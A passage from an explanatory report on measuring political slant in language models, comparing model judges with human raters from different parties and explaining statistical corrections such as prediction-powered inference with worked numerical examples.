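| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4 | 99–100% accuracy on 200 answers labelled by people |
| Faulborn and colleagues | A classifier trained on 1,320 answers labelled by one researcher | F1 of 0.93 on answers labelled by two researchers, after dropping uncertain cases |
| *Navigating the digital spectrum* | The tested model itself | 95% match with the stance stated in its text, where that was clear |
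| Wachter and colleagues | Mistral Small | The paper calls for validation when others apply the method |

Recognising agreement is easier than judging slant, and the accuracy figures are high. But Faulborn and colleagues lost about a third of their data by dropping uncertain cases, and the missing answers were probably more hedged than the rest.

A judge's leaning could also still affect the score when answers are hedged. Suppose a test has ten left-wing and ten right-wing statements, and the tested model clearly accepts three on each side and gives hedged support to four more on each side. If the judge counts all hedged support as agreement, the model agrees with seven statements on each side and scores 0. If the judge counts hedged support as agreement for left-wing statements but as neutral for right-wing ones, the model agrees with seven left-wing statements and three right-wing ones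 and scores +40.

High overall accuracy does little to rule out this error. Röttger and colleagues told the models to take a clear stance, and only 10 of the 200 answers in their human check expressed neither agreement nor disagreement.

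## Human raters as the reference

Readers from different parties may see slant in different places. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had those readers rate the slant of model responses. In 2026, the Washington Post reused the questions from this Stanford and Dartmouth study.

### From paired answers to a slant score

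The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one about whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay at its current level. Then 10,007 Americans made 18 judgments each, for a total of 180,126. They compared the answers in pairs without seeing the models' names, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*.

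As Grimmer described in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, respondents chose the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. The last step was to average these evaluations for each model, as Hall explains in *AI's Political Architecture*.

Suppose a verdict of left-leaning slant counts as +1, right-leaning as −1 and no slant as 0. If 100 people judge a model's answers and 27 see a left slant, 10 a right slant and 63 none, the average score is (27 − 10) / 100 = +0.17. The score would be the same with 17 left verdicts and no right ones, or with 50 left and 33 right, so researchers also need to report how often people saw any slant.

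OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of 0.17 towards the Democrats, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.02 (the study gives Democratic slant a negative sign). Fox Business reports that people saw a left slant in o3's answers on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. For Gemini, they saw a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on 21. The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower count, 24 of 30, for a widely used model it does not name. These counts show how consistently a model leans but not how strongly, since a model could lean very slightly on all 30 topics.

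When raters judge answers in pairs, each verdict also depends on the other answer. A mildly left-leaning answer may look neutral beside a strongly left-leaning one, so if most of the 24 models lean left, the scores could understate that lean. Letting raters call both answers biased reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

### What Democrats and Republicans saw

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw a left slant in nearly every model's answers. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and the slant looked stronger to Republicans. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest.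 The average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

The Democrats' ratings are more informative because readers who share a leaning have the most reason to overlook it. On whether to abolish the death penalty, people rated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen as quite left-leaning, one from Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning, so they were not simply assuming that anything written by AI leans left.

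The researchers repeated the survey in late summer 2025 with newer models. This time, people rated Grok as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats in all five models for which Hall gives results by party, but Democrats still saw it in three of them.

Developers have since replaced those models. In the Washington Post's test, a newer Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any rival. A reporter coded the answers, so the difference from earlier results could come from changes in Grok or from the change of rater.

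### What a request for neutrality changed

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more ambivalent wording, such as "complex" and "careful consideration". People saw less slant in them, rated them as better and trusted them more. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

Wording clearly affects how slanted people think an answer is, but an answer that seems less slanted may not have more balanced arguments. An essay can call an issue complex and still give three arguments for one side and one for the other. Researchers could test whether people respond to tone by adding cautious phrases to an answer without changing its arguments. If people then saw less slant, the tone would be the reason.

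The models could write answers that people found more neutral, but they were poor at predicting which answers people would find slanted. Grimmer told Fox Business that models "can't assess bias in the same way that our respondents could", and Hall writes that their grades often differ from the public's. This is direct evidence against replacing these raters with a model judge. But this evidence comes from 2025 models, and neither account gives the size or direction of the gap.

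### The case for people as arbiters

Hall argues that contested political questions have no correct answer to grade a model against. He would rely on the perceptions of ordinary Americans, since they use the models and decide whether to trust them. He also doubts that the public would accept companies' ratings of their own models.

Another practical advantage of human raters is that researchers can ask which party they support, then balance the sample or weight the results. A survey company can recruit 500 Republicans, for example. A model judge has no party membership to record, and its answers to political questions are themselves in dispute.

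For these reasons, perceived slant is worth measuring in its own right, but it is a less reliable standard for the slant of the text itself.

### When an accurate answer looks slanted

If a model correctly reports that a policy failed, supporters of the policy may see the answer as slanted against them. Making the answer look more neutral could make it less accurate. Hall acknowledges this weakness and told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

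Westwood and colleagues don't believe this explains their results. Their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many of them. The argument about values is convincing for the death penalty but less so for tariffs, whose effects economists can measure. The agreement between parties doesn't rule it out either, because a Democrat can notice that an accurate answer helps the Democrats and mark it as left-leaning. The researchers plan to test questions on which the facts are clear.

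A model's instructions can also create some of the slant that people see. Like the Washington Post's test, the study told the models to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title, as Schaul reports. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the Post's test and removed its constraints step by step:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: answers with only left-leaning arguments |
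|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The version without the word limit is closest to the longer answers that the 10,007 Americans read. Removing the remaining instructions cut GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers by almost half, so the people in the original study may have seen more slant than ordinary answers contain. The post's author suspects that the word "essay" encourages a model to argue for one side, but the measured difference was within the margin of error.

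The last row includes only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removes questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, where rejecting an unpopular idea can count as left-wing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model in the same family as GPT-5.5, coded the answers. Its labels matched 178 of the Post's 180, which makes a large coding error unlikely.

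### A midpoint depends on the sample

In the earlier example of an invented model, Democrats rated its explanations at 0 and Republicans at +30. The mean is +15 if the sample has equal numbers from each party, +12 if 60% are Democrats, and +18 if 60% are Republicans. The explanations are the same in all three cases, and no statistical rule determines which sample has the right centre.

Westwood and colleagues used a nationally representative sample, which makes sense for describing how Americans see the models. But the sample reflects only the centre of American opinion in one year. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out that conservatives in many English-speaking countries accept public healthcare systems that American politics treats as left-wing. An answer supporting such a system could look left-leaning to raters in Houston and unremarkable to raters in Toronto.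 The American midpoint also moves, as it did when many Republicans came to support tariffs, so a model's score can change even if its answers don't.

Political categories that suit one country may not suit another. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), which presents a collection of Dutch news articles, found that "progressive" and "conservative" seemed more relevant to its raters than "left" and "right". Nearly half of the raters described themselves as left-leaning and only about 20% as right-leaning, so an unweighted average would have given left-leaning raters as a group more than twice the influence of right-leaning ones.

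### Human coders react to labels too

The Austrian experiment in which party names changed models' labels replicated an earlier one with people. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017), Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer gave ten coders the same 200 statements on immigration, each randomly attributed to one of the four parties or to none.

Seeing the Greens' name made coders 22 percentage points more likely to label a statement as positive towards immigration. According to Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 19 of those points came from the "neutral" category and three from "negative". The name mostly led coders to assign a position to statements they would otherwise have called neutral or unclear, and rarely led them to reverse a clear position. This fits Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's conclusion that coders rely on party names when a statement is ambiguous.

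The far-right Freedom Party's name had the opposite effect. The article's abstract suggests that the name led to fewer anti-immigration labels, but the regression that Vallejo Vera and Driggers reproduce clearly shows a shift towards them.

Raters' own politics can also affect their ratings. *EVINCE* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Budak and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans rated the same news articles. Republicans often saw coverage of Republican scandals as negatively biased, while Democrats saw it as neutral. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) cites experiments by van der Velden in which coders' ideology and political knowledge affected how they judged political stances.

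Raters sometimes mistake the mention of a policy they dislike for hostile reporting. *In Plain Sight* (2019), a study of bias in American news, gives the example of a liberal annotator who reads that a politician supports an anti-abortion law and marks this detail as negative bias. The politician's supporters might consider the same detail a compliment.

The effect of party is sometimes small. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other raters to label a typical opinion as agreeing that global warming is a serious concern. If 40% of the other raters chose that label, about 42% of Republicans would. Women were 1.04 times as likely as other raters to choose it, so party mattered about as much as gender. Those raters only had to recognise a stance on one issue, whereas deciding whether a text is fair leaves more room for a rater's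 own views.

### Disagreement that is not error

People can read a text carefully and still disagree about whether it is fair, so low agreement between raters is not necessarily a sign of careless work, though researchers often treat it as one.

Suppose several Democrats and Republicans label 100 answers as slanted or not slanted. Every Democrat marks the same 20 answers as slanted, and every Republican marks those 20 plus 30 others. A Democrat and a Republican then agree on 70 answers, compared with 50 expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa between them is 0.40. Within each party, kappa is 1. Many researchers would doubt the labels because of the 0.40, even though nobody in this example labeled carelessly.

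A model judge that marked only the 20 answers that Democrats find slanted, on every run, would be more consistent than the mixed panel, but it would miss 30 of the 50 that Republicans find slanted. If the panel had more Democrats than Republicans, a majority vote would produce the Democrats' labels, and the judge would appear 100% accurate. Similarly, the 85% agreement between Anthropic's human graders doesn't mean that people get 15% of cases wrong, or that a judge with 92% agreement is better than they are.

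Politics seems to explain at least some of the disagreement between raters. *MBIC* (2021), a set of news sentences labelled for media bias, reports a kappa of only 0.21 between raters. Raters with similar political views agreed more with each other, especially liberals. The researchers left 149 sentences unlabelled because neither "biased" nor "impartial" won a majority. Dropping such sentences makes the remaining labels look more reliable, but it removes the cases on which a political judge most needs testing.

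Carelessness and vague instructions also lower agreement, so a low kappa alone doesn't show the cause. Researchers can ask the same raters to relabel some answers a few weeks later. Raters who repeat their labels probably hold a stable view, while those who often change them may be guessing. If raters also agree more within parties than between them, that would be further evidence of political disagreement.

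### How models get back into human labels

A human reference removes the circularity only if people make the judgments themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% did so when given no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

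These estimates are for writing tasks, and a chatbot saves a worker less effort when the task is to choose between "left" and "right". But a program can now complete the whole survey. Westwood, who worked on the study of perceived slant, built an automated respondent in 2025 that passed 99.8% of the attention checks researchers use to catch bots and careless participants. That result doesn't show how many respondents are programs.

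Even if only a minority of human raters get their labels from a chatbot, those labels can hide part of a model judge's error. Suppose people would score an answer at +20 and a chatbot would score it at +5. If 30% of the raters pass the task to the chatbot, the "human" average is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = +15.5. A model judge that also gives +5 would then appear to be 10.5 points too low, when its real error is 15. Adding more raters from the same source would not help.

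Honest raters can also repeat a model's errors if they see its label before choosing their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Suggestions from a language model did not make the annotators faster but did make them more confident. Many annotators adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers evaluated models against those labels, the models' measured performance rose.

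A human check should therefore hide the model's label as well as the author's name. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports a check of this kind on 30 of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, and its author agreed with all 30. This is better evidence than approval of labels the rater can already see, but it is still the judgment of one person, who was arguing that the Post had exaggerated the bias.

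### What a sound human reference needs

Researchers should record each rater's party or political leaning before the rating begins, so that the texts can't influence the answer. They should recruit enough people from each side to report each side's results separately, even if one side is a small share of the population, and apply population weights afterwards. Outside the United States, they need categories that fit the country's politics.

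Raters should not know which model wrote an answer. A rater who expects Grok to be conservative may let the name influence the rating, as the Austrian coders did with party names. Beliefs about bias also affect how people respond to a model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a model was less persuasive when people heard that it was biased against their party. Removing the name is not always enough, since the answer may mention the developer.

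Each answer needs several raters from each side. With one Democrat and one Republican, a difference between them could come from their parties or from their individual habits. Researchers should also keep the individual labels. *In Plain Sight* used two annotators, who discussed their disagreements until they settled on a single "gold-standard" label. Discussion can correct an oversight, but anyone who receives only the final label can't tell whether the case was clear or the annotators compromised.

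Results by group show what an average conceals. Here are invented scores for two answers:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Answer B | −15 | +10 | +35 | +10 |

Democrats, Republicans and independents all see the same mild left slant in A. Democrats think B leans right, while Republicans think it leans strongly left. A model judge that scores both A and B at +10 matches the average human rating exactly, but only the independents agree with that score for B.

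Tests of even-handedness need the same precautions, even though their raters judge quality instead of slant. In Hall's data, Republicans gave higher ratings to Republican-slanted answers than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. A panel drawn from one party could therefore rate one of two equally good essays lower. All three groups gave their highest ratings to unslanted answers, so the parties' standards overlap.

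Westwood and colleagues' study meets most of these requirements, but surveys of its size are too expensive to run regularly. The Algorithms+Elections Project asked the ChatGPT users in its test about their party, ideology and voting plans. However, it had two language models rate the slant of ChatGPT's answers, so it has no human ratings to use as a reference, only data on the political leanings of the people who received the answers.

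## Correcting model grades with human labels

Researchers can avoid the cost of large surveys by combining human labels with model grades. People label a few hundred answers, and a judge model grades those answers and thousands more. Researchers then use the average gap between the human labels and the judge's grades to correct the judge's overall result.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name. For an average, the formula is:

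corrected average = average model grade on all answers + average of (human label − model grade) on the labelled answers

Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regressions and other statistics, and proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever errors the predicting model makes. A judge with a strong political leaning makes the interval wider, but it doesn't bias the corrected average towards that leaning.

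### A worked correction

The judge in the earlier example detected 60% of left-slanting answers and 90% of right-slanting ones. When 30% of answers slanted left and 20% slanted right, it labeled 18% as left and 18% as right. If left counts as +1, right as −1 and neither as 0, the true average is +0.10, but the judge's average over 10,000 answers is 0.

People now label another 400 answers, chosen at random, which the judge also grades. With typical luck, the results are:

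| Human label | Judge's grade | Answers | Human label − judge's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 72 | 0 |
| Left | Neither | 48 | +1 |
| Right | Right | 72 | 0 |
| Right | Neither | 8 | −1 |
| Neither | Neither | 200 | 0 |

The differences add up to 48 − 8 = 40, or +0.10 per answer. Adding this to the judge's average of 0 gives a corrected slant of +0.10.

The margin of error at 95% confidence depends on how much the differences vary (a variance of 0.13) and how much the judge's grades vary (0.36):

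1.96 × √(0.13 / 400 + 0.36 / 10,000) ≈ 0.04

The 400 human labels alone would also average +0.10, but with a margin of error of about 0.07, because the labels have a higher variance (0.49) than the differences do. Without the judge, people would have to label about 1,360 answers to match the precision of the corrected result.

The gain comes from cancelling some of the chance variation in the sample. Suppose the 400 answers happened to include 130 that slant left instead of 120. The human average would rise to +0.125. The judge would recognize only 78 of the 130, so the corrected slant would rise only to +0.11.

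A poor judge can make the result less precise. If the judge picked left, right or neither at random, the corrected average would still be unbiased, but its margin of error would grow to about 0.11, wider than if researchers used the human labels alone. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the differences between the judge's grades and the human labels vary more than the human labels do.

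Researchers can also get more information from the same judge by keeping its probabilities instead of only its top label. An answer that the judge considers 55% likely to be left and 45% likely to be neither left nor right would then count as +0.55 instead of +1. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using probabilities instead of labels can materially affect the precision of corrected results.

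The method also suits scores near the maximum, such as Anthropic's for even-handedness. Suppose a grader passes 99% of 1,350 pairs. People then read 300 other pairs and find nine uneven ones that the grader passed, and no even-handed ones that it failed. The corrected score is 96%, give or take 2 points. Nearly all the useful information comes from pairs that the grader passed.

### Which answers people label

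Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method, *design-based supervised learning*, for studies that use the labels in a regression. A researcher might want to know, for instance, whether a model's answers lean further left on immigration than on taxes. The method gives every answer a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of selection for human labelling

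The second part applies only to answers that people labelled. The predicted label comes from a statistical model that uses the judge's grade and anything else known about the answer. In the simplest case, the predicted label is the judge's grade.

If researchers draw their 400 answers from within the 10,000, each answer has a 0.04 probability of being selected. A left-slanting answer that the judge missed then gets a value of 0 + 1 / 0.04 = +25. This exceeds the scale's maximum of 1 because the answer also stands in for 24 others that nobody checked. With 48 such errors and 8 in the opposite direction, the corrections add up to 25 × 40 = 1,000, which is again +0.10 per answer across the 10,000.

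The selection probabilities don't have to be equal. Researchers could label 200 of the 1,000 answers on which the judge's confidence was lowest and 200 of the other 9,000, then give each error a weight of 5 in the first group and 45 in the second. But they must know the probabilities, and every answer must have some chance of selection. Checking only the answers that a judge flagged gives the rest no chance of selection, and would miss every error in the example.

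Egami and colleagues show that uncorrected labels can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In one simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, a 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested real labels from a language model that was 77.6% accurate at detecting misinformation. The uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and its interval almost never contained the true value. After correction with 100 human labels, the interval contained the true value 96.2% of the time. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxic language, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the improvement over human labels alone was just 0.1 points.

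These guarantees hold only if the labelled answers are representative of the rest. Labels for one version of a chatbot may not represent the next version's answers, so a developer that tests every release needs new labels each time. The labels should also be separate from any that researchers used to choose the judge. A classifier chosen because it scored best on one set of labels, as Röttger and colleagues' was, will tend to look slightly more accurate on those labels than it really is.

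Most importantly, the method treats the human labels as correct. If 30% of them came from a chatbot that made the same errors as the judge, the correction in the example would shrink from +0.10 to +0.07, and the margin of error would not reflect this bias.

### A separate correction for each tested model

Labelling 400 answers from every tested model is expensive. Measuring the judge's error on one model and applying the correction to all of them costs less, but it removes only the shift in grades common to all models, not the judge's bias for or against a particular model.

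Take models A and B from the earlier equation, with true leanings of +20 and +5. Suppose the judge places B 15 points too far right and A, its own model, 35 points too far right, so their scores are −10 and −15. Human labels for B give a correction of +15. If researchers apply it to both models, B moves to +5 and A to 0, so A still appears to the right of B. Human labels for A would give a correction of +35, which would move A to its true position of +20.

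Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a shared correction can make a real comparison much worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the right one. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, according to the benchmark's answer key.

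| Gemma's lead over Qwen (percentage points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction measured on Qwen, applied to both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate corrections, same formula | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Separate corrections, PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction used the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing:

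corrected accuracy = (share judged correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of about 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. When both models share one correction, the formula divides the uncorrected gap by the shared J. The judge's false gap of −12.7 points therefore became −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33, and the confidence interval firmly excluded zero.

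Separate corrections with the same formula avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval with Mistral Large as the judge ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that gives less weight to a poor judge's grades, got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. Most of its intervals did not contain the true value.

The maths questions are closer to a comparison of leading chatbots, because the two models were almost tied (a true gap of 0.3 points). The judges were moderately accurate on both models, with no clear difference in accuracy between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The PPI++ estimates were within about 1.2 points of the true gap, and their intervals included it. The top four models in Anthropic's 2025 even-handedness evaluation were only three points apart,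 so an error like the shared correction's could easily have changed their order.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for every tested model, and weakening the conclusions when these values are poor. But measuring them requires human labels for every model, so much of the labeling that a shared correction would save has to be done anyway.

Separate corrections also address part of Hall's objection to self-grading. If people label a random sample of Claude's answers, the corrected average is valid even when Claude is the judge, and the choice of judge affects only its precision.

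### Estimating the judge's biases and the result together

A correction to an average doesn't explain where the judge's errors come from. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, estimates several possible biases and the tested models' scores in a single regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the framework in detail at the UK AI Security Institute. In words, one version is:

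underlying score = overall average + grader's usual level + tested model's level + grader's treatment of that model

The last three terms closely match the general shift, true leaning and special treatment in the earlier equation. The underlying score is continuous, and the regression estimates the cut-offs that turn it into grades from 1 to 10, so the step from 4 to 5 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10. The approach is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every term.

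In one simulated example, a person and two model judges grade answers from two language models, and each model judge is related to one of the tested models. In the regression, each model judge appears to favour the model it is related to, but the plausible ranges partly overlap, so the researcher would need more data to be sure.

Agreement rates can be misleading, as another simulated example shows. The graders appear to disagree badly, with a Krippendorff's alpha below zero. Agreement is much higher once the regression adjusts for how strict or lenient each grader usually is, so most of the disagreement came from these consistent differences. For political slant, the same analysis could distinguish a judge that places every answer ten points too far right from one that misjudges particular answers.

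The framework can also treat graders as members of groups. Dubois and colleagues use humans and model judges as the groups, but a political study could use Democrats, Republicans and model judges, and estimate each group's typical position and the variation within it.

All of these examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover biases that someone built in. Its performance on political grades is still unknown. The method also assumes that the regression has the right form, which prediction-powered inference doesn't need to assume.

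The basic version sets the zero point of the scale at the average across all graders. With one person and two model judges, two-thirds of that average comes from the judges, so a leaning they share would shift the zero point. To avoid this, researchers would have to take the zero point from the human graders, much as *Play Favorites* used human ratings as the baseline for self-preference.

### How much human labels helped in practice

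Baumann and colleagues, whose replications of published labelling tasks produced many wrong conclusions, also measured how easily a researcher could get a wrong conclusion on purpose. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they looked for at least one combination of model and prompt that gave the wrong result:

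| Wrong conclusion | Hypotheses for which some combination produced it |
|---|---|
| A significant difference where none existed | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where one existed | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the wrong direction | 68.3% |

These figures are the worst results from 90 or more combinations of model and prompt, since each task had 18 models and at least five prompts. They show what a determined researcher could do, while an honest researcher using the best models faces an error rate of about 31%. Even when choosing only among the seven best models, a researcher could produce a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

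Even when the models correctly found a difference, their estimates of its size were off by 41–77% on average, depending on the model. This is a serious problem for political scores because people quote them as amounts. High agreement between human annotators didn't predict a lower risk of error.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the errors. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did little, and false positives stayed at 30–38%. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced them to about 10%. Formal corrections, including design-based supervised learning, also greatly reduced false positives, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mix did. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Using human labels to choose the best model for each task reduced the risk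 by only about 4 points.

These results are less favourable to correction than the worked example, in which the judge cut the margin of error almost in half. The likely reason is that many of the replicated tasks were much harder for the models than grading is for the judge in the example, which errs on 14% of answers and never confuses left with right. Baumann and colleagues also dropped texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error, which favours the human-only method, and human labels of political slant would rarely be so clean.

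Even with correction, a researcher can try twenty judge models and publish the most convenient result. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tested.

### Four remedies compared

Correction is the most expensive of the main remedies for circularity, and the only one that checks the judge against people:

| Remedy | Added cost | What it can reduce | What remains |
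|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | One set of model grades | Preference for the judge's own family | Leanings that different companies' models share |
| Mixed panel | One set of grades per judge | Errors that differ between judges | Errors that the judges share |
| Masking | Rewriting the answers and grading them again | Reactions to the names of parties, countries or authors | Reactions to style and arguments |
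| Correction | Several hundred human labels for each tested model | Any average error, measured against the labels | Errors in single grades and bias in the labels |

Changing the type of judge may help less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of grader called a decision model. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models made nearly all of the same confident mistakes as one decision model.

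Masking takes little effort, and it may become more important as judges improve. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which isn't about politics, visible labels moved the judges' scores by more than two points in 53–99% of cases, and stronger models reacted more. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), by contrast, people rated flawed arguments as more logical when told that a human had written them, while language models hardly reacted to these source labels. Researchers should therefore mask the answers for human labellers as well as for the judge.

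The human labelling time needed for correction rises quickly with the number of models and raters. If three Democrats and three Republicans rate each of 400 answers from six models, they produce 14,400 ratings, which takes 240 hours at one minute each. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that about 200 hours of human labelling of feedback on computer programs reduced the largest error in the model judges' results to 1.2%, half that of the best panel of models.

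Researchers can combine these remedies by masking the answers, averaging the grades of several judges to reduce noise, and then correcting that average with human labels. They can also train the judge on human labels first. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, untrained models exaggerated the link between an article's sentiment and its perceived ideology, and training on human labels brought their judgments closer to people's. Researchers would still need a fresh set of human labels to correct the grades of a judge trained this way.

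### What correction cannot decide

Correction fixes an average but doesn't change the individual grades, so in the worked example the judge still misses about 1,400 slanted answers out of 10,000.

Correcting a model's overall scores with human labels also doesn't show that its scores on each criterion are accurate. Feuer and colleagues found that model judges' scores on supposedly separate criteria, such as style and correctness, often correlated above 0.93. A developer that reports five kinds of bias, as OpenAI does, would need human labels for each kind.

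The corrected score also depends on who provides the labels. Suppose Democrats find that 25% of the answers slant left and Republicans find that 35% do, while both find that 20% slant right. The same judge, with the same average of 0, then has three possible corrected results:

| Labels used | Corrected slant |
|---|---|
| Democrats | +0.05 |
| Republicans | +0.15 |
| Both, with equal weight | +0.10 |

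Each result correctly estimates what that group of labellers would find if it read all the answers. The margin of error accounts for which answers happened to be sampled, but not for the choice of labellers.

The labellers' instructions matter just as much. If people labelled ChatGPT's answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the corrected score would measure compliance with the Model Spec more accurately, but it wouldn't show whether the Model Spec is neutral.
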